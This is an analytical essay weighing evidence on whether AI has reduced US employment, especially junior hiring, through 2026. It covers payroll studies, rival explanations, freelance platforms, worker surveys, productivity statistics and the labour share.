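The most suggestive result uses Anthropic's data on whether people ask its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. In occupations where users more often hand the task over, young workers' employment fell further, by about 10% for each standard deviation on this measure. In occupations where users mostly ask for help, it did not fall further, and employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. High interest rates or poor schooling wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

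Although the shortfall is large for the people affected, it is small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point difference in growth for that 57% amounts to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

The timing of the shortfall also fits poorly with AI agents as the cause. By the same measure, it had already reached 15% in July 2025, three months before the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. It grew by almost half a point a month before agents could do much work alone, and by about a third of a point a month over the following eleven months, when they improved quickly. Chatbots could have caused the earlier growth, and firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of better models. But if agents were already replacing junior staff in large numbers, the shortfall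 should have started to grow faster.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either change could have reduced junior hiring in the same occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations with similar exposure to each. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the records since 2018.

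| What the comparison allows for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly, so over-hiring by technology companies can't be the main cause.

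Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear whether the smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect. It is better if graduates have struggled because the pandemic disrupted their studies. However, language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for. With all three factors included, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes zero and is therefore consistent with no effect.

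The exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell 30 points by 2026. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, and over-hiring and its reversal don't easily explain them.

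National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where a change in how the government weights its survey may explain some of the difference. ADP's sample also includes few firms with under ten employees, so it would miss young programmers who found work at start-ups.

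Another rival explanation is that remote work makes it harder for firms to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as their payroll records allowed and still found a link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires. The disagreement probably comes from differences between the datasets, neither of which covers everyone.

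### The rest of the labour market

Researchers at the regional Federal Reserve banks mostly agree that workers in AI-exposed occupations are having trouble getting jobs, and that layoffs are not the cause. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find new jobs. In January the Dallas Fed attributed lower employment of exposed young workers mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, for example from education, and found little role for slower job-finding among the unemployed. The findings can both be true, since one explains unemployment and the other employment, but the first points to people who are already unemployed and the second to people entering from outside the labour force.

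Hiring has slowed well beyond jobs exposed to AI. According to *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), less exposed workers account for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. AI can therefore directly explain at most about half of the fall, and probably less, because whatever made it harder for builders and nurses to find jobs presumably affected programmers too. Some displaced office workers may have competed for the less exposed jobs, which would raise AI's share slightly.

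Economists call these conditions a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. Employers keep their existing staff and advertise few new posts, which hurts first-time jobseekers most. In research reported by CIO Dive, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while the rate for older workers stayed largely stable. They describe AI's role as "narrow, early and age-specific".

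New graduates are a useful test of AI's effect on employment because many start in the office jobs most exposed to it. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the following summer using the government's monthly household survey. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. It finds no unusual rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raises the rate by nearly two points but doesn't change that result.

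*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Such moves may explain why the studies seem to conflict. A computer science graduate who can't get a programming job and manages a shop instead still counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, while ADP's show one fewer young programmer. Averaging over all graduates also dilutes any effect on the most exposed ones.

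However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that young graduates as a whole work in jobs that don't need a degree less often now than in 2017. It concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be causing their weak job market.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, a shortfall of about 4.5%, than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The two organizations name interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes. Their estimate also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and there is no strong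 reason to expect that as the population ages. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was only 3% to 8% below its recent average.

Economists have not yet found a fall in total employment that they can attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement and cite a 2025 Yale Budget Lab study in support. The Economic Innovation Group (2025) found that the workers most exposed to AI were the least likely to have left the labour force a year later, and that their rate of leaving had been roughly flat since 2022. A Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that particular groups have been harmed. That seems too cautious about young workers in exposed jobs, whose hiring has clearly fallen, but it is fair to say that the cause remains uncertain.

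Wage data give no clearer evidence of AI's effect. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper for the investment firm Apollo, reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was largest for service workers and absent for top earners. One would expect the reverse from a technology that mostly does office work, and ADP's payroll records show little difference in pay, so something other than AI probably caused much of the decline.

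### Freelancers and firms

Clients can stop hiring freelancers from one week to the next, so AI's effects should appear in online freelance marketplaces before they appear in payrolls. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on Upwork in the most affected fields, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that on another large platform, job advertisements for writing and coding fell 21% relative to those for manual-intensive work within eight months of the release.

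Both studies compare affected fields with others on the same platform, which removes the effect of interest rates on freelancing overall. They can't track clients who moved to another site or began doing the work themselves, perhaps with ChatGPT's help. They also cover 2022 and 2023, when AI could write drafts and snippets of code but couldn't deliver a finished project, yet it still reduced demand for freelancers on those platforms.

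Firms have reported less change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% at European firms that adopted it, without reducing employment in the short run. Firms that adopt new technology early tend to be better run than others, which makes it difficult to isolate AI's effect by comparing the two. Both studies collected their data before the agents of late 2026 existed.

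Evidence on current agents comes mostly from the companies that develop them. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, but Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its research from start to finish. Neither company reports how much more it produces per employee. Both also differ from ordinary firms because their staff build the agents and have more compute than almost anyone else.

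### What workers hand over to AI

Surveys can show changes within jobs that payroll data miss. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran a survey covering ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of employed respondents said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to other people. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%.

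Ipsos recruits its panel at random by postal address, so the 20% is probably within two or three points of the true figure. This shows that handing a colleague's task to AI has become fairly common, but the survey doesn't measure how much work has moved. It counts a chart that took a colleague an hour a month the same as a contractor's full-time job. Five members of one team could also all report the same chart, because the question covers the team's delegation as well as the respondent's own. If everyone in the 20% had moved two hours of other people's work a week to AI, the total would be about 1% of all working hours.

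Workers' other answers suggest that they used AI more as a tool than as a colleague, since it usually did only part of a task. They used about two thirds of its output with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. They reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, perhaps in some cases because people did them more thoroughly.

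People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people are probably no better at estimating the time they save.

AI also adds work. In Epoch AI's March survey, 27% of employed people who used AI at work said it had replaced existing tasks, and 21% said it had created new ones. Some of the new tasks may involve checking AI output, and the survey doesn't report hours for either group, so the difference between the two figures is weak evidence of the net effect.

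In a YouGov survey of people with jobs, published by Fortune (2026), few said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The survey left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for work, or who had never been hired.

### Productivity

American output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at that rate while hours worked stayed the same, as it would in an economy with extra AI workers. Over the whole year, though, productivity rose only 2.4%, close to its annual average of 2.2% since 1947 and 2.3% since the end of 2019, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT.

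A single quarter's figures can mislead. BLS first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised that figure when new data increased its estimate of output. Its first estimate for the full year was 2.1%, according to its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Monthly job growth also varies. Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and 165,000 in October, then cut jobs in November. The October figure comes from PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the other jobs figures come from Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

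Between 2007 and 2019, American productivity grew 1.5% a year, 0.9 percentage points less than in the latest year. If AI workers accounted for all of that difference, they would have added 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3% to the American workforce, the equivalent of about 2 million people. The true number is probably well below that, since productivity growth had already picked up before there were any AI agents. It could be higher only if productivity would have grown by less than 1.5% without AI.

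Even this small number is hard to interpret because of the boom in AI investment, which was 1.4% of American output in early 2026. Building a data centre adds to output before the centre runs any AI agents. Strong demand also lets other firms sell more without hiring, which temporarily raises output per hour whether or not anyone uses AI.

Much of the equipment is imported, which can cause statisticians to undercount American output. Suppose a data centre in Texas pays $30,000 for a chip that Nvidia designed in California and had made in Taiwan for $6,000. Statisticians add $30,000 to investment. If they also subtract $30,000 as an import, the purchase adds nothing to American output, even though $24,000 of the price paid for work and ideas in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the statistics omit most of the income Nvidia generates in the country, that this has lowered measured economic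 growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

Correcting the error would raise measured productivity growth, but it wouldn't show that AI agents were doing more work. The missing income comes from selling chips, and Nvidia would earn it even if every chip sat idle after delivery. By 2028, the corrected figure could look like a productivity miracle whether or not the agents were useful.

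Slow reorganisation biases the productivity figures downward. A firm that spends a year rewriting its procedures for agents pays for those hours but has nothing extra to sell that year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, once the new arrangements raise output. Firms that started reorganising in 2025 could be near the bottom of that curve. But the same argument can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, so it becomes less convincing with each year that passes without the predicted rise.

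The labour share, or spending on wages relative to output, looks at first like the strongest evidence of substitution. It fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, on BLS's measure, which covers businesses outside farming and gives lower figures than the usual measure for the whole economy. Real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, far less than productivity.

AI companies' revenue is still too small for compute to have replaced much of the American wage bill. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $105 billion a year worldwide, while American employers spend roughly $16 trillion on wages and benefits. Even if all that revenue had come out of American pay, it would be less than 1% of the total. The labour share has also been declining since about 2000. High profits are a more likely cause of its latest fall than AI, since nonfinancial companies' profit per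 unit of output rose by 18.7% in a year.

### Extra workers, better tools or a boom

The investment boom is the easiest of the three to see in the national figures, because its effects on output are large enough to measure whether or not agents do useful work. Most of what happens inside firms fits the view of AI as a better tool, since people hand over parts of tasks, edit the results and keep their jobs.

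The argument that AI systems act as extra workers rests on junior hiring. A partner in an accounting firm who once needed three trainees may now need two, because AI drafts what the third used to draft. Payroll data would look the same whether the AI was a tool that made the partner more productive or a worker that replaced the trainee. The difference would show when the firm added more AI. A hundred more real workers would let the firm take on more clients, but a hundred more agents would add little if the partner still had to set and check every task.

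By that standard, the data up to late 2026 look like the effect of better tools during an investment boom, with AI replacing some beginners in occupations exposed to it. The payroll records end in June, before the best current agents appeared, and most firms had barely begun to reorganise around the earlier ones. A workforce of AI agents that grows several-fold a year could be too small to notice in one year's statistics but obvious in the next year's.
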